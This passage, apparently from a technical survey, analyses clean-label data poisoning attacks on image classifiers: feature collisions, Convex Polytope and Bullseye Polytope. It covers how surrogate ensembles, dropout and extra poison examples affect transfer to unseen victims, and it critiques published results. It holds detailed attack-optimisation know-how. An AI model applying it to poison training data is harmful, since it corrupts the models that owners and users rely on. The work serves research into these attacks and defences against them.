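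The formula gives two conditions for transfer: the victim's model is sensitive to small changes, and the gradients align. The paper adds a third condition, that the surrogate's loss shouldn't depend too heavily on the particular data used to train it. Otherwise the attacker may settle on a solution that exists only for that surrogate.

By the same reasoning, a collision requires more than a single well-aligned direction. The attacker wants to move all 2,048 entries of the victim's feature vector by the right amount, and each entry has its own gradient.

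In the poisoning experiments, the surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. The victims also included random forests, small neural networks and a convolutional network. The two tasks were distinguishing the digits 8 and 9 after training on 500 examples, and recognising one person's face among six people.

The best surrogates generally matched the victim's regularisation, the training penalty that keeps a model simple, but strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates seemed to transfer better to linear victims whatever the victims' regularisation. For evasion, the best surrogates were the most strongly regularised. Attacks computed on a surrogate were sometimes more damaging than those computed on the victim's own model, probably because a smoother surrogate makes a good solution easier to find.

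These attacks aimed to raise the victim's overall error, and the poison could make up as much as 20% of the training data. None was a feature collision against a single target, and no surrogate was a deep network. The regularisation finding is therefore at most a reasonable hint for a collision attacker.

### Colliding in several feature spaces at once

If the problem is that the poison example fits one surrogate too closely, the natural remedy is to use more surrogates. With m surrogate extractors f₁ to fₘ and k poison examples x₁ to xₖ, Zhu and colleagues minimise this sum:

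Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(xⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

For each surrogate and each poison example, the numerator is the usual squared distance to the target in feature space. The denominator is the squared length of the target's feature vector, which keeps any one surrogate from dominating the sum. Suppose the target's vector has length 10 in one surrogate and 100 in another, and the poison example is 1 away from the target in the first and 10 away in the second. Each distance is a tenth of the vector's length, so both surrogates contribute 0.01. Without the denominator, the second would count a hundred times as much as the first.

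In the toy example, an attacker who has both A and B must raise both pixels of the ship. The collision then holds in any extractor that uses either pixel or a mixture of the two. More generally, each added surrogate rules out images that collide only because of a quirk in the other surrogates.

The theory of Yao and colleagues supports this approach for evasion attacks. For simple networks, one of the main terms in their upper limit on the attacker's shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of surrogates, so using four times as many surrogates halves it. They also show that surrogates should vary in their predictions for the altered image, and that simpler surrogates help if the attack is overfitting. The last recommendation fits what Demontis and colleagues found for evasion but not for poisoning, where matching the surrogate to the victim generally worked better.

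The diversity of the surrogate networks may matter more than their number. Gupta and colleagues saw no sign that transfer improved as they went from one surrogate to seven, but their surrogates all had the same design and the same training data.

Adding surrogates only partly solves the problem. Zhu and colleagues used 18, three from each of six architectures, and plain collisions still never passed a 50% success rate. One difficulty is the number of conditions the poison example has to meet. If each surrogate's feature vector had 512 entries, an exact collision in all 18 would impose 9,216 conditions, three times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values. The attacker has to settle for an approximate collision in every surrogate, and the victim's extractor adds further error.

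Requiring a poison image to match the target in many feature spaces can also make the alteration visible, apparently because the easiest way to meet that requirement is to draw the target into the image. When Zhu and colleagues altered photographs of hooks to collide with a photograph of a fish, the fish's tail became visible in one of them and almost the whole fish in another.

### More surrogates through dropout

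Each additional surrogate takes up memory, and the attacker has to compute gradients through all of them at every step. Zhu and colleagues therefore use dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network, to get some of the benefit of more surrogates. They leave it on while computing the poison examples, so each surrogate is a slightly different network at every step.

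At each step, dropout turns off each unit in its layers with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.25, about three-quarters of the units stay on and their outputs grow by a third, which keeps the average output the same. A single stored network can provide a huge number of variants this way. The poison example can't depend on any particular unit, because that unit may be off at the next step.

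The three surrogates of each architecture used dropout rates of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 during both their training and the attack. The victims' networks had no dropout. In an example with one target, dropout reduced the lowest loss that plain collisions reached on the victim's network, and it helped the convex-hull version of the attack considerably more. The variants that dropout produces from one network share most of their weights, so they are presumably less diverse than separately trained networks.

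Dropout makes the objective change randomly from step to step, so it is harder to minimise. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reduces this noise by running each surrogate several times per step, with different units dropped each time, and averaging the feature vectors. The paper calls this multi-draw dropout. Using three draws instead of one raised the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack by 8.5 percentage points when the victim retrained the whole network.

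Against frozen extractors, going from three dropout draws to five added only about one percentage point on average over the course of the attack. Making a set of poison examples took 47 minutes with one draw, 88 with three and 141 with five. Multi-draw dropout did not help Convex Polytope, the convex-hull attack of Zhu and colleagues.

### Surrogates trained on different photographs

In the tests described so far, the surrogates and the victim's extractor were trained on the same photographs. An attacker may not have those photographs, and two networks trained on different samples may pick up different peculiarities. Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. both tested how much this matters, using frozen extractors and the CIFAR-10 frog and ships.

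Aghakhani and colleagues trained the victim's extractors on the first 2,400 photographs of each class. For the test with no overlap, they trained the surrogates on the next 2,400. For the test with 50% overlap, they used photographs 1,201 to 3,600, so half of the surrogates' data was also the victim's. They ran both Convex Polytope and their own attack.

With 50% overlap, the paper's own attack beat Convex Polytope by about 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the number of dropout draws. With no overlap, that advantage almost disappeared, and both attacks succeeded much less often, only about 20–25% of the time averaged over the victims' networks. A better arrangement of the poison examples seems to help only if the surrogates are a reasonable guide to the victim's feature space.

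The extractors in the earlier tests learned from 4,800 photographs per class, twice as many as in this one, so some of the drop in success rates could come from weaker extractors rather than from the lack of shared photographs. The comparison between no overlap and 50% overlap doesn't have this problem.

Zhu and colleagues reversed the test, training the surrogates on the first 2,400 photographs of each class and varying the victim's data. They used a weaker set of 12 surrogates from four architectures. When the victim's training data didn't overlap with the surrogates', the attack still worked on some networks with architectures not used in the surrogates. It transferred better to large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to smaller ones such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit more to their training data, which would make them more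 likely to fit the poison, but they didn't test this.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on increasingly large sets of CIFAR-10 photographs, from 5,000 to 45,000 in steps of 5,000. As the training sets grew, images that collided in one network became more likely to collide in the next, until the effect levelled off. But the overlap between successive training sets also grew, from 50% to 89%, so it isn't clear whether the larger sets or the greater overlap caused the increase.

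Neither overlap test included plain feature collisions. Because they did worse than Convex Polytope when the surrogates and the victim shared all their training data, their success rate with no shared data is probably below 20–25%. Aghakhani and colleagues describe the test with no overlap as much more restrictive than the usual assumptions in poisoning research, but all the photographs still came from CIFAR-10. An attacker who had to guess what kind of data the victim's extractor was trained on would be even less likely to succeed.

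## Why surround the target instead of matching it?

A plain collision is hard to achieve because each of the five altered ships has to match the frog in every surrogate's feature space. Zhu and colleagues found that the frog is still forced into the ship class if its feature vector lies in the ships' convex hull, which means that some weighted average of the ships' feature vectors equals the frog's. This condition is looser because no individual ship has to be near the frog.

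### The guarantee and its proof

Write p₁ to pₖ for the feature vectors of the poison examples and q for that of the target. According to the proposition, these two conditions are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that puts all the poison examples in the poison class also puts the target there.
2. The target lies in the convex hull of the poison examples: q = Σ cⱼpⱼ, with weights cⱼ that are non-negative and sum to one.

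The second condition implies the first. If a linear classifier puts all the poison examples in the poison class, then the poison class's score minus any other class's score is positive at every pⱼ. This difference has the form s(z) = w·z + b at a point z, and the weights sum to one, so s(q) = Σ cⱼs(pⱼ). That is an average of positive numbers, so it is also positive. The poison class therefore scores higher than every other class at the target.

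For the other direction, suppose the target lies outside the hull. Let u be the point of the hull closest to q, and let v = u − q. Every poison example must satisfy v·(pⱼ − u) ≥ 0. If one didn't, a small step from u toward it would stay inside the hull and come closer to q, which contradicts the choice of u. Now draw a boundary halfway between q and u, at right angles to v:

h(z) = v·(z − (q + u)/2)

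At each poison example, h(pⱼ) = v·(pⱼ − u) + ½‖v‖², which is at least ½‖v‖² and so positive. At the target, h(q) = −½‖v‖², which is negative. A classifier that gives the poison class the score h(z) and every other class a score of zero labels all the poison examples as the attacker wants, but not the target. So the first condition fails whenever the second does. (The published proof draws the boundary through u itself, which leaves a gap when a poison example lies exactly on it. The halfway boundary avoids this.)

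The guarantee holds whatever clean data the victim uses, but only if the victim's classifier fits every poison example, which may be impossible. If the target frog also lay in the convex hull of the clean frogs in the training set, then by the same proposition, any linear classifier that fit those frogs would also classify the target as a frog, so no linear classifier could fit both the clean frogs and the poison.

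An attack can also succeed without the guarantee, because the proposition covers every possible linear classifier and the victim trains only one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a single poison at (2.5, 1) captured a target at (3.5, 1), even though the target was outside the poison's hull, which is just the poison itself.

### Two poison examples, two units away

In the same example, class A has a training point at (0, 0), class B has one at (4, 0), and the target is at (3.5, 1). The attacker now adds two poison examples instead of one, both labelled A, at (3.5, 3) and (3.5, −1). The target is halfway between them, two units from each.

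| Poison examples | Maximum-margin boundary | Target's label |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3) and (3.5, −1) | x = 3.75 | A |
| (3.5, 3) only | y = 0.86x − 1.71 | B |
| (3.5, −1) only | y = −0.5x + 1.375 | B |

With both poison examples in place, the boundary has to pass between them and the class B point, and the target is on their side. With only the upper one, the boundary is at a height of 1.29 at x = 3.5, so the target is just below it, in class B. With only the lower one, the target is also in class B, by a wider margin.

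A single poison example at (2, 1) also failed earlier, although it was only 1.5 units from the target. Two poison examples on opposite sides of the target can therefore succeed even when they are farther from it than a single example that fails.

### Convex Polytope

Zhu and colleagues call their attack Convex Polytope, after the shape that the poison examples form around the target. With m surrogate extractors f₁ to fₘ, the attacker minimises this sum (leaving out a constant factor):

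Σᵢ ‖Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

For each surrogate i, the weights cᵢⱼ must be non-negative and sum to one, and the images must stay within the perturbation bound. The attacker chooses one set of images for all surrogates but can choose different weights for each, so the frog may be halfway between two ships in one feature space and close to a third ship in another.

Optimising images and weights together is awkward, so the algorithm alternates between them:

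1. Hold the images fixed and find the best weights for each surrogate. The attacker repeatedly takes a gradient step on the weights and then replaces them with the nearest valid set. If a step gives weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, for example, the nearest valid weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take one gradient step on the images. This requires a calculation through all 18 surrogates, which is why there is only one step.
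3. Clip any colour value that has moved outside the bound.

The attacker repeats this for up to 4,000 rounds, starting each search for weights from the previous round's result.

Surrounding the target imposes far fewer conditions than matching it. With 512 features per surrogate, a plain collision imposes 9,216 conditions on each image, or 46,080 on five images, which have only 15,360 colour values to adjust if they come from CIFAR-10. Convex Polytope imposes 9,216 conditions on the five images together, so there are more adjustable values than conditions. An exact solution may still not exist within the perturbation bound, but the attacker has a much better chance of getting close.

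The looser goal of surrounding the target also makes the poison harder to see. In Zhu and colleagues' poisoned photographs of hooks, plain collisions left the target fish partly visible, while Convex Polytope left almost no trace of it.

In their frozen-extractor tests, Zhu and colleagues used the same five ship images against each of 50 frog images. Aghakhani and colleagues reported that Convex Polytope beat plain collisions by an average of 20 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues called the original comparison incomplete and found that plain collisions did better than Convex Polytope on unseen extractors when the attacker had 250 poison examples.

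### Is the hull a bigger target?

Zhu and colleagues also argue that surrounding the target leaves more room for error when the victim's feature space differs from the surrogates'. Suppose an attack on some victim is certain to work if the remaining distance is below ρ. In a plain collision, the target must fall inside a ball of radius ρ around a single poison example. In Convex Polytope, it can be within ρ of any point in the poison examples' convex hull, a region with a larger volume.

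If every poison example is at least a distance γ inside the poison class's side of the boundary, so is every weighted average of them, and these averages make up their convex hull. A target less than γ from the hull therefore still gets the poison label. This extends the condition for a single collision, where the target had to be closer to the poison example than that example was to the boundary.

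In the two-dimensional example, suppose the victim's extractor moves both poison examples 0.2 to the left, to x = 3.3. The boundary is now at x = 3.65, so the margin is 0.35. The target is no longer in the poison examples' hull, but it is still in class A because the miss of 0.2 is smaller than the margin. If the poison examples move 0.6 to the left instead, the boundary is at x = 3.45, and the attack fails because the miss of 0.6 is greater than the margin of 0.55.

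The poison examples can also move up or down by almost two units without the target leaving the hull. If ρ is 0.5, a circle around one poison example covers 0.79 square units, while the region within 0.5 of the line segment between the two examples covers 4.79, about six times as much.

The flipped-photograph test by Schwarzschild and colleagues offers some support for surrounding the target. Flipping the target moves it in feature space while the poison examples stay where they are. After the flip, plain collisions almost always failed, while the success rate of Convex Polytope fell only from 88% to 40%. But the two attacks used different networks and different numbers of poison examples, so the geometry may not explain the whole difference.

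### Five points in 512 dimensions

The two-dimensional picture is misleading because real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Five points span at most four dimensions, because only four directions lead from one of them to the others. In a 512-dimensional space, their hull therefore has no volume, just as a line segment in a plane has no area. To lie in the hull, the target has to satisfy at least 508 equations exactly.

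The attacker can try to satisfy these equations in the surrogates, but if an unseen extractor shifts the feature vectors even slightly, the target will usually no longer lie exactly in the hull. The exception is an extractor whose features are an affine function of a surrogate's, but real extractors do not match that closely. So the guarantee almost never applies exactly to an unseen victim, though the target's closeness to the hull can transfer.

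Far larger sets of points have the same problem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested how often a new image falls in the convex hull of a whole training set. The researchers passed CIFAR images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and kept a random selection of its 512 features. The hull of the 50,000 training images contained 92% of the test images with 10 features, 21% with 20, and 0% with 30.

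According to a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the others as d grows, unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 512 dimensions, that is more than 10⁷⁴ points. These probabilities don't apply in the surrogates' feature spaces, where the attacker places the poison examples deliberately, but the attacker can't do that in the victim's feature space, which they have never seen.

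The same result helps the attacker in one respect. A frog photograph will hardly ever lie in the convex hull of the victim's clean frogs, so the two guarantees should rarely conflict.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that feature space only appears to be high-dimensional. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a second network could compress the 128 features of the last hidden layer to between four and eight numbers, then reconstruct the features with almost no loss of classification accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images did lie in the hull of the training images.

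This doesn't restore the attacker's guarantee. The compression is nonlinear, so a point can be between two others in the compressed space and still be outside their hull in feature space, where the victim's linear classifier operates. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training images predicted correct classification better than being inside their hull did, which suggests that the attack can work even when the target is slightly outside the poisons' hull.

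The dimension argument also weakens the claim about volume. If the victim's extractor shifted the target in a random direction, only about 4/512 of the shift's squared length, or less than 1%, would be along the hull. The rest would move the target off the hull, so the hull would tolerate hardly more error than a single point. Real errors probably don't point in random directions, and if features vary in only a few ways, the hull could absorb a larger share. Even so, I suspect the smaller number of conditions matters more than the extra volume.

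### Bullseye Polytope

Aghakhani and colleagues noticed a different weakness. Once the target is inside the hull in a surrogate's feature space, the Convex Polytope objective is zero, and moving the target further in can't lower it. The target therefore tends to end up near the hull's edge.

In the two-dimensional example, poison examples at (3.5, 1.1) and (3.5, −2.9) also have the target in their hull, with weights of 0.975 and 0.025. The objective is zero, as for the symmetrical pair. But if the victim's extractor moves these poison examples down by 0.2, the target falls outside the hull, whereas the symmetrical pair could move by almost two units and still have the target in its hull.

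Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes all the weights at 1/k, so that the target must be at the average of the poison examples:

Σᵢ ‖(1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The bound on each colour value is the same as before. The attacker no longer has to search for weights, so each round is one gradient step on the images, followed by clipping.

Convex Polytope also starts with equal weights, but Aghakhani and colleagues observed that they became uneven almost immediately. When the algorithm optimises the weights, it assigns larger ones to the poison examples already closest to the target, and the others contribute little.

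To check that centring the target was what helped, rather than simply fixing the weights in advance, the researchers tested nine other sets of fixed weights. They measured how even each set was by its entropy:

H = −Σ cⱼ log₂ cⱼ

Five equal weights have an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, the highest possible. The more one poison example dominates, the lower the entropy. Sets with higher entropy generally had higher success rates, especially against architectures that were not among the surrogates. Convex Polytope's own weights had an average entropy of about 1.70 bits, equivalent to only 3.2 equally weighted poison examples.

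Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that a target well inside the hull is less likely to fall outside it in the victim's feature space. This is probably not the full explanation, because the dimension argument implies that most directions lead out of the hull from its centre as well as from its edge.

Surrounding the target may also help because averaging several poison examples reduces error. Suppose the victim's extractor adds an independent random error of typical length 1 to each poison example's feature vector. The error in a weighted average of these vectors, with weights cⱼ, then has typical length √(Σ cⱼ²). This is 0.45 for five equal weights and 0.64 for weights of 0.60, 0.17, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04, compared with 1 for a single poison example.

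Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because all the poison examples come from the same surrogates and have the same target. The benefit would therefore be smaller. The entropy test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that more even weights will do better.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for equal weights. The order of the poison examples in the training data shouldn't matter, and by a theorem about functions of sets, any such function depends only on an average of some features of the set's members. But these features may not be the ones the extractor computes, and Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not a formal proof.

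### Several photographs of one target

Equal weights also make it easy to attack an object rather than a single photograph of it. The attacker replaces the target's feature vector with the average feature vector of several photographs of the object and otherwise runs the attack as before.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every three or four degrees. They used 14 cars that the clean models classified correctly more than 90% of the time, and tried to make the poisoned models label them as frogs. With a frozen extractor and five poison examples, using five photographs of the target car instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to just under 50%. The attacker still needs photographs of the target car, but no longer has to know which image the victim's model will see.

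### Is a collision a special case?

Zhu and colleagues describe the plain collision attack on several surrogates as a special case of Convex Polytope in which every weight is 1/k. Aghakhani and colleagues correctly reject this, as the formulas show.

For one surrogate, write p̄ for the average of the poison examples' feature vectors. Leaving out the division by the target's squared length, the collision objective splits into two parts:

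Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − q‖² = k‖p̄ − q‖² + Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − p̄‖²

The first part measures how far the average is from the target, and the second measures how spread out the poison examples are around that average. Setting every weight in Convex Polytope to 1/k gives ‖p̄ − q‖², which is the first part without the factor k. The second part is missing, so the two objectives differ whenever there is more than one poison example.

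The poison examples at (3.5, 3) and (3.5, −1) average exactly to the target, so the equal-weight objective is zero. The collision objective, however, is 4 + 4 = 8. An attacker minimising it would keep pulling both points toward the target even though the attack already works.

Convex Polytope with equal weights is Bullseye Polytope, not a feature collision. Zhu and colleagues are still right that Convex Polytope's condition is looser than exact collision, because poison examples that all collide with the target also have the target in their convex hull, but the target can lie in the hull without every example colliding with it.

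The spread term may also explain why collisions are harder to achieve and leave more visible traces. A collision has to remove all the differences among the five base ships in feature space, while Bullseye Polytope only has to move the ships' average.

As expected, surrounding the target also helps when the attacker knows the extractor, so its advantage is not limited to transfer. Xu and colleagues attacked a known, frozen ResNet-18 with Bullseye Polytope and with plain collisions. On the targets that clean models had classified most reliably during training, Bullseye Polytope succeeded about 50% of the time and plain collisions about 1%. On the least reliably classified targets, the rates were 95% and 28%. *SAGE* reports a similar gap on a known extractor, 95–100% against 15–35%.

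### Speed and success with a frozen extractor

Aghakhani and colleagues compared their attack with Convex Polytope in the setting that Zhu and colleagues had used. The version with three dropout draws per step succeeded 7.44 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope.

That figure is an average over all 4,000 rounds of the attack. Bullseye Polytope improved faster, so some of the gap comes from its early lead, and the difference at the end may be smaller. After 800 rounds, the plain version of Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 42.5% of trials and Convex Polytope in 37.25%.

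The difference in speed is much larger. Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes to run 4,000 rounds, compared with 47 for plain Bullseye Polytope and 88 for the three-draw version.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the search for weights took about 15 of the 17 hours. They attributed this to two operations, checking after each step whether the new weights were better and replacing them with the nearest valid set. Zhu and colleagues had expected the search to take much less computation than the step on the images, because there are only five weights per surrogate.

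They thought the algorithm could be made faster but left it unchanged to keep the comparison fair. The best weights for a surrogate depend only on the inner products among six feature vectors, those of the five poison examples and the target, so a solver built for problems this small should be fast. Much of the 21-fold difference may therefore come from this implementation rather than from searching for weights in itself.

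Convex Polytope's slowness has still affected later research. Xu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they needed to run thousands of attacks, and a single Convex Polytope attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 for a plain collision.

Frogs and ships were also a fairly easy pair to attack. Aghakhani and colleagues ran the three-draw attack on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets for each, and the average success rate was 40.8%, compared with 47.3% for frogs labelled as ships. The attack did much worse when the poison class was aeroplanes or deer.

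Loosening the perturbation bound beyond 0.05 didn't help much. With five poison examples and 800 rounds, plain Bullseye Polytope succeeded 4.5% of the time at a bound of 0.01, 33% at 0.03 and about 40% at 0.05. Raising the bound to 0.1 or 0.3 added no more than three percentage points. By then, the average of the poison examples was about as close to the target in the surrogates' feature spaces as it would get.

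Most of the remaining failures occurred because the victim's training set contained clean frogs so close to the target that the classifier still labelled it a frog. In most of these cases, the classifier also labelled some of the altered ships as frogs, which breaks the condition the hull guarantee depends on. At a bound of 0.1, the victims' classifiers labelled only 84% of the poison examples as ships, although all of them were labelled as ships in the training data.

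## What do more poison examples buy?

If five altered ship images fail to make the victim's model classify the frog as a ship, the attacker can try again with ten or fifty. How much that helps depends on why the first five failed.

The poison ships may all have landed too far from the target frog in the victim's feature space. The attacker can't predict where the victim's extractor will put each ship, so using more ships improves the chance that one lands close. When Zhu and colleagues compare plain collisions with their own attack, they measure only the distance from the target to the nearest poison example, so an extra example helps by that measure only if it lands closer than the others.

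The ship images may also have enclosed the target poorly. A convex hull with more vertices covers more of the feature space, and an average of many feature vectors is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

Alternatively, the attack may have failed because clean frogs outnumbered altered ships near the target in feature space. Suppose three clean frogs and two altered ships in the training set all have nearly the same feature vector as the target, so the classifier can't separate them. If nothing else in the data constrains it, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier assigns that point a ship probability of 2/5, the ships' share of the examples there, and it still labels the target a frog. Adding three more altered ships raises that share to 5/8, and the classifier labels the target a ship, although no poison example is closer to it than before.

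Outvoting requires a classifier that doesn't fit all its training data. The maximum-margin classifier in the earlier two-dimensional examples depends only on the points nearest the boundary, so a second copy of a poison example would not move it.

### From three poison examples to twenty-five

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of altered ships in the frog-and-ship test, using plain Bullseye Polytope with 800 rounds of optimisation and a perturbation bound of 0.1. They averaged the results over the same eight frozen extractors as before. Six of these shared an architecture with the surrogates, so the result is mostly gray-box.

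| Poison examples | Share of the victim's 50 ships | Success rate | Poison examples the victim labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% | 82% |
| 5 | 10% | 42.5% | 84% |
| 7 | 14% | 49.5% | 87% |
| 10 | 20% | 57.75% | 89% |

With 25 poison examples (half of all the ships), the success rate was 75%. Each additional example raised the rate by less than the one before, adding about 7 percentage points between three and five examples, under 3 between seven and ten, and little more than 1 between ten and 25.

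The researchers found that larger sets generally did not surround the target better. The optimisation loss, which measures how far the average of the poison examples is from the target in the surrogates' feature spaces, fell slightly in some cases but mostly did not change. This makes sense for Bullseye Polytope, because the average of ten ordinary ships probably starts about as far from the frog as the average of five, so the attacker has to move it about as far.

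Aghakhani and colleagues therefore favour outvoting as the explanation. It fits the earlier failures, in which clean frogs lay very close to the target, because more altered ships are more likely to outnumber those frogs. The last column of the table also supports it, since the classifier classified a growing share of the poison examples as ships.

The evidence from the loss is weaker than it looks, however. It rules out a better enclosure on the surrogates, but the attack has to work in the victim's feature space, where averaging more examples could reduce the error even if the loss on the surrogates stays the same. If a single poison example has a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two examples have correlation ρ, the typical error of an average of k examples is:

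√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With uncorrelated errors, this falls from 0.58 for three examples to 0.32 for ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only from 0.82 to 0.74 and cannot go below 0.71. The errors are probably correlated, so outvoting remains the better explanation. Measuring the distance between the average and the target on the victims' own extractors would show whether it is correct.

Convex Polytope also improved, from 37.25% with five poison examples to 51.25% with ten. But it took 603 minutes to compute a set of ten, compared with seven minutes for Bullseye Polytope, whose running time hardly depends on the number of examples.

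### Do extra examples act like extra tries?

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested larger numbers of poison examples under stricter conditions. Their victims trained a linear classifier on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, using frozen feature extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100. The perturbation bound was 8 steps, and the researchers chose the target and the poison class at random. They ran 100 trials for each number of poison examples (50, 100 and 250) and kept the training set the same size.

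These results allow a rough test of the idea that more examples are just more tries. Let s be the success rate with 50 poison examples. If every further batch of 50 had the same independent chance of success, the attack would fail only when all the batches failed, so the success rate with k examples would be:

1 − (1 − s)^(k/50)

| Attack | Victim's extractor | 50 examples | 100: predicted | 100: observed | 250: predicted | 250: observed |
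|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, one surrogate | Unseen | 7% | 14% | 5% | 30% | 17% |
| Collision, several surrogates | Unseen | 19.5% | 35% | 33% | 66% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope, one surrogate | Unseen | 8% | 15% | 2.5% | 34% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope, several surrogates | Unseen | 22% | 39% | 28% | 71% | 37% |
| Collision | Known | 23% | 41% | 59% | 73% | 93% |
| Convex Polytope | Known | 24% | 42% | 38% | 75% | 49% |

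With one surrogate, collisions fell well short of the prediction, though the dip from 7% to 5% is within the margin of error. The tries were not independent, because every poison example came from the same surrogate and was limited by the features that surrogate misses. The earlier toy extractors A and B, which each output a different pixel, are the extreme case. Ships altered with A alone don't move at all in B's feature space, so using 250 of them works no better than using one.

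Using several surrogates removes some of the shared blind spots, and the predictions for collisions were almost exactly right in this case. That is only weak evidence that the ensemble made the tries independent, because the formula takes its starting value from the first of the three points, so only two points test it. The standard error of the first point, 2.8 percentage points, also makes the prediction for 250 examples uncertain by about 6 points either way.

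Other formulas fit just as well. For example, a straight line that starts at 7% and rises by 0.25 percentage points per poison example gives 19.5%, 32% and 69.5%. The line has one more adjustable number than the independence formula and no theoretical basis.

Some targets are much easier to attack than others, which is a further reason to doubt that independent tries explain the match. Xu and colleagues ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on photographs of aeroplanes, with eight trials each, against networks trained from scratch. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in less than 40% of their trials.

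The differences between targets were largest when there was little poison. In another of their tests, on photographs of dogs, poisoning 0.1% of the training set succeeded 26% of the time against the targets that clean models had classified most reliably and 66% of the time against those classified least reliably. At 1%, the rates were 96% and 99%. The victims in these tests trained their own extractors, so the exact figures don't apply to frozen extractors, but the same researchers found large differences between targets with frozen extractors too.

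Such differences make the success rate grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because extra tries are wasted on targets where the attack has already succeeded or never will. Suppose that for 40% of targets, a batch of 50 poison examples succeeds with probability 0.55, and for the other 60% it never succeeds. The average success rate is then 22%, as for Convex Polytope with several surrogates. Independent batches would raise it to 32% with 100 examples and 39% with 250, much closer to the observed 28% and 37% than the original predictions were.

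The 40% and 55% are invented, but the example shows that a shortfall can occur without shared blind spots. It also makes the good fit for collisions harder to explain. If targets differ, independent tries alone should have fallen short there too, so something else, such as outvoting, may have made up the difference.

For Bullseye Polytope in Aghakhani and colleagues' test, the same formula starts from 28% with three examples and correctly predicts 42% with five. Its predictions of 67% with ten and 94% with 25 are well above the observed rates.

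### Where the extractor is known

An attacker who has the victim's extractor knows where the poison examples will land in feature space. Extra tries can still help a little, since some ships are easier to bring close to the frog than others. But the success rates for collisions were 18 and 20 percentage points higher than the independence formula predicts, and both differences are more than twice their standard errors. The poison examples seem to have reinforced one another, as they would if they had to outweigh the clean frogs.

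Convex Polytope gained much less, which is evidence against better enclosure as the main benefit, because an attack designed to enclose the target should gain the most from more corners. Its objective probably becomes too easy to satisfy. With 250 ships to combine, the attacker may find a weighted average near the frog while barely changing most of them, and the ships that barely move add no ship-labelled examples near the target. A plain collision attack avoids this problem because it has to move every ship toward the frog.

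Extending the comparison down to 25 poison examples would help show whether the votes have to pass a threshold, but the published figures conflict. For what appears to be the same test, Schwarzschild and colleagues report a success rate for collisions of 22% in one table and 16% in another. If the 22% figure is correct, doubling the number of poison examples to 50 barely raised the success rate.

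The arrangement of the poison examples can matter more than their number. In this benchmark, Bullseye Polytope with 25 examples succeeded 85% of the time against the known extractor, while collisions with 100 examples succeeded only 59% of the time.

### How far to trust the 69%

Ensemble collisions succeeded 69% of the time with 250 poison examples. This is much higher than the other results on supposedly unseen extractors, but there are several reasons to treat it with caution.

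The victim's training set had 250 images per class, and the attacker altered images from only one class, so 250 poison examples would replace that entire class. In the running example, the victim would learn what a ship is solely from images that the attacker had pushed toward the frog. This differs greatly from hiding a few bad images among many good ones, so some of the jump between 100 and 250 poison examples may come from the lack of clean ships.

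The victims' architectures may also have been more familiar to the attacker than the label "black-box" implies. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the ensemble only as "several architectures", and their README for the benchmark's official code doesn't list them either. But the paper lists only three designs for its CIFAR-100 extractors: ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. The black-box test uses the last two as victims. If the ensemble came from that list, it would include at least one victim's architecture, because any two of the three designs do.

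The results also suggest that the test was gray-box, or even that the ensemble contained the victims' actual extractors. Ensemble collisions succeeded 17%, 40% and 79% of the time against the extractor the attacker knew, and 19.5%, 33% and 69% against the "unseen" ones. This gap is small, whereas an attack normally does much worse against extractors outside its own set of surrogates.

For the ensemble attacks on unseen extractors, the published standard errors match 200 trials at 50 and 100 poison examples but only 100 trials at 250. Perhaps the researchers tested only one of the two victims with 250 examples, or ran half as many trials on each. If they left out the harder victim, part of the increase would not come from the added poison examples.

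With a single surrogate, where the meaning of "unseen" is clear, collisions reached 17% after the attacker had apparently poisoned a whole class.

### Neither the share nor the count is enough

Researchers usually state the poison budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this convention by holding the share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poison examples from five to 500. In each attack's original set-up, the success rate of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while the success rate of collisions rose from 46% to 78%. Victims retrained their whole network in the collision tests but kept the extractor frozen in the Convex Polytope tests. At 1% poison, either attack could therefore appear stronger, depending on the size of the dataset.

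They repeated the experiment under the standard conditions, with a known, frozen extractor. Together with the earlier results, the new ones show what happens when the number of poison examples stays the same and the amount of clean data changes.

| Poison examples | Training images | Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
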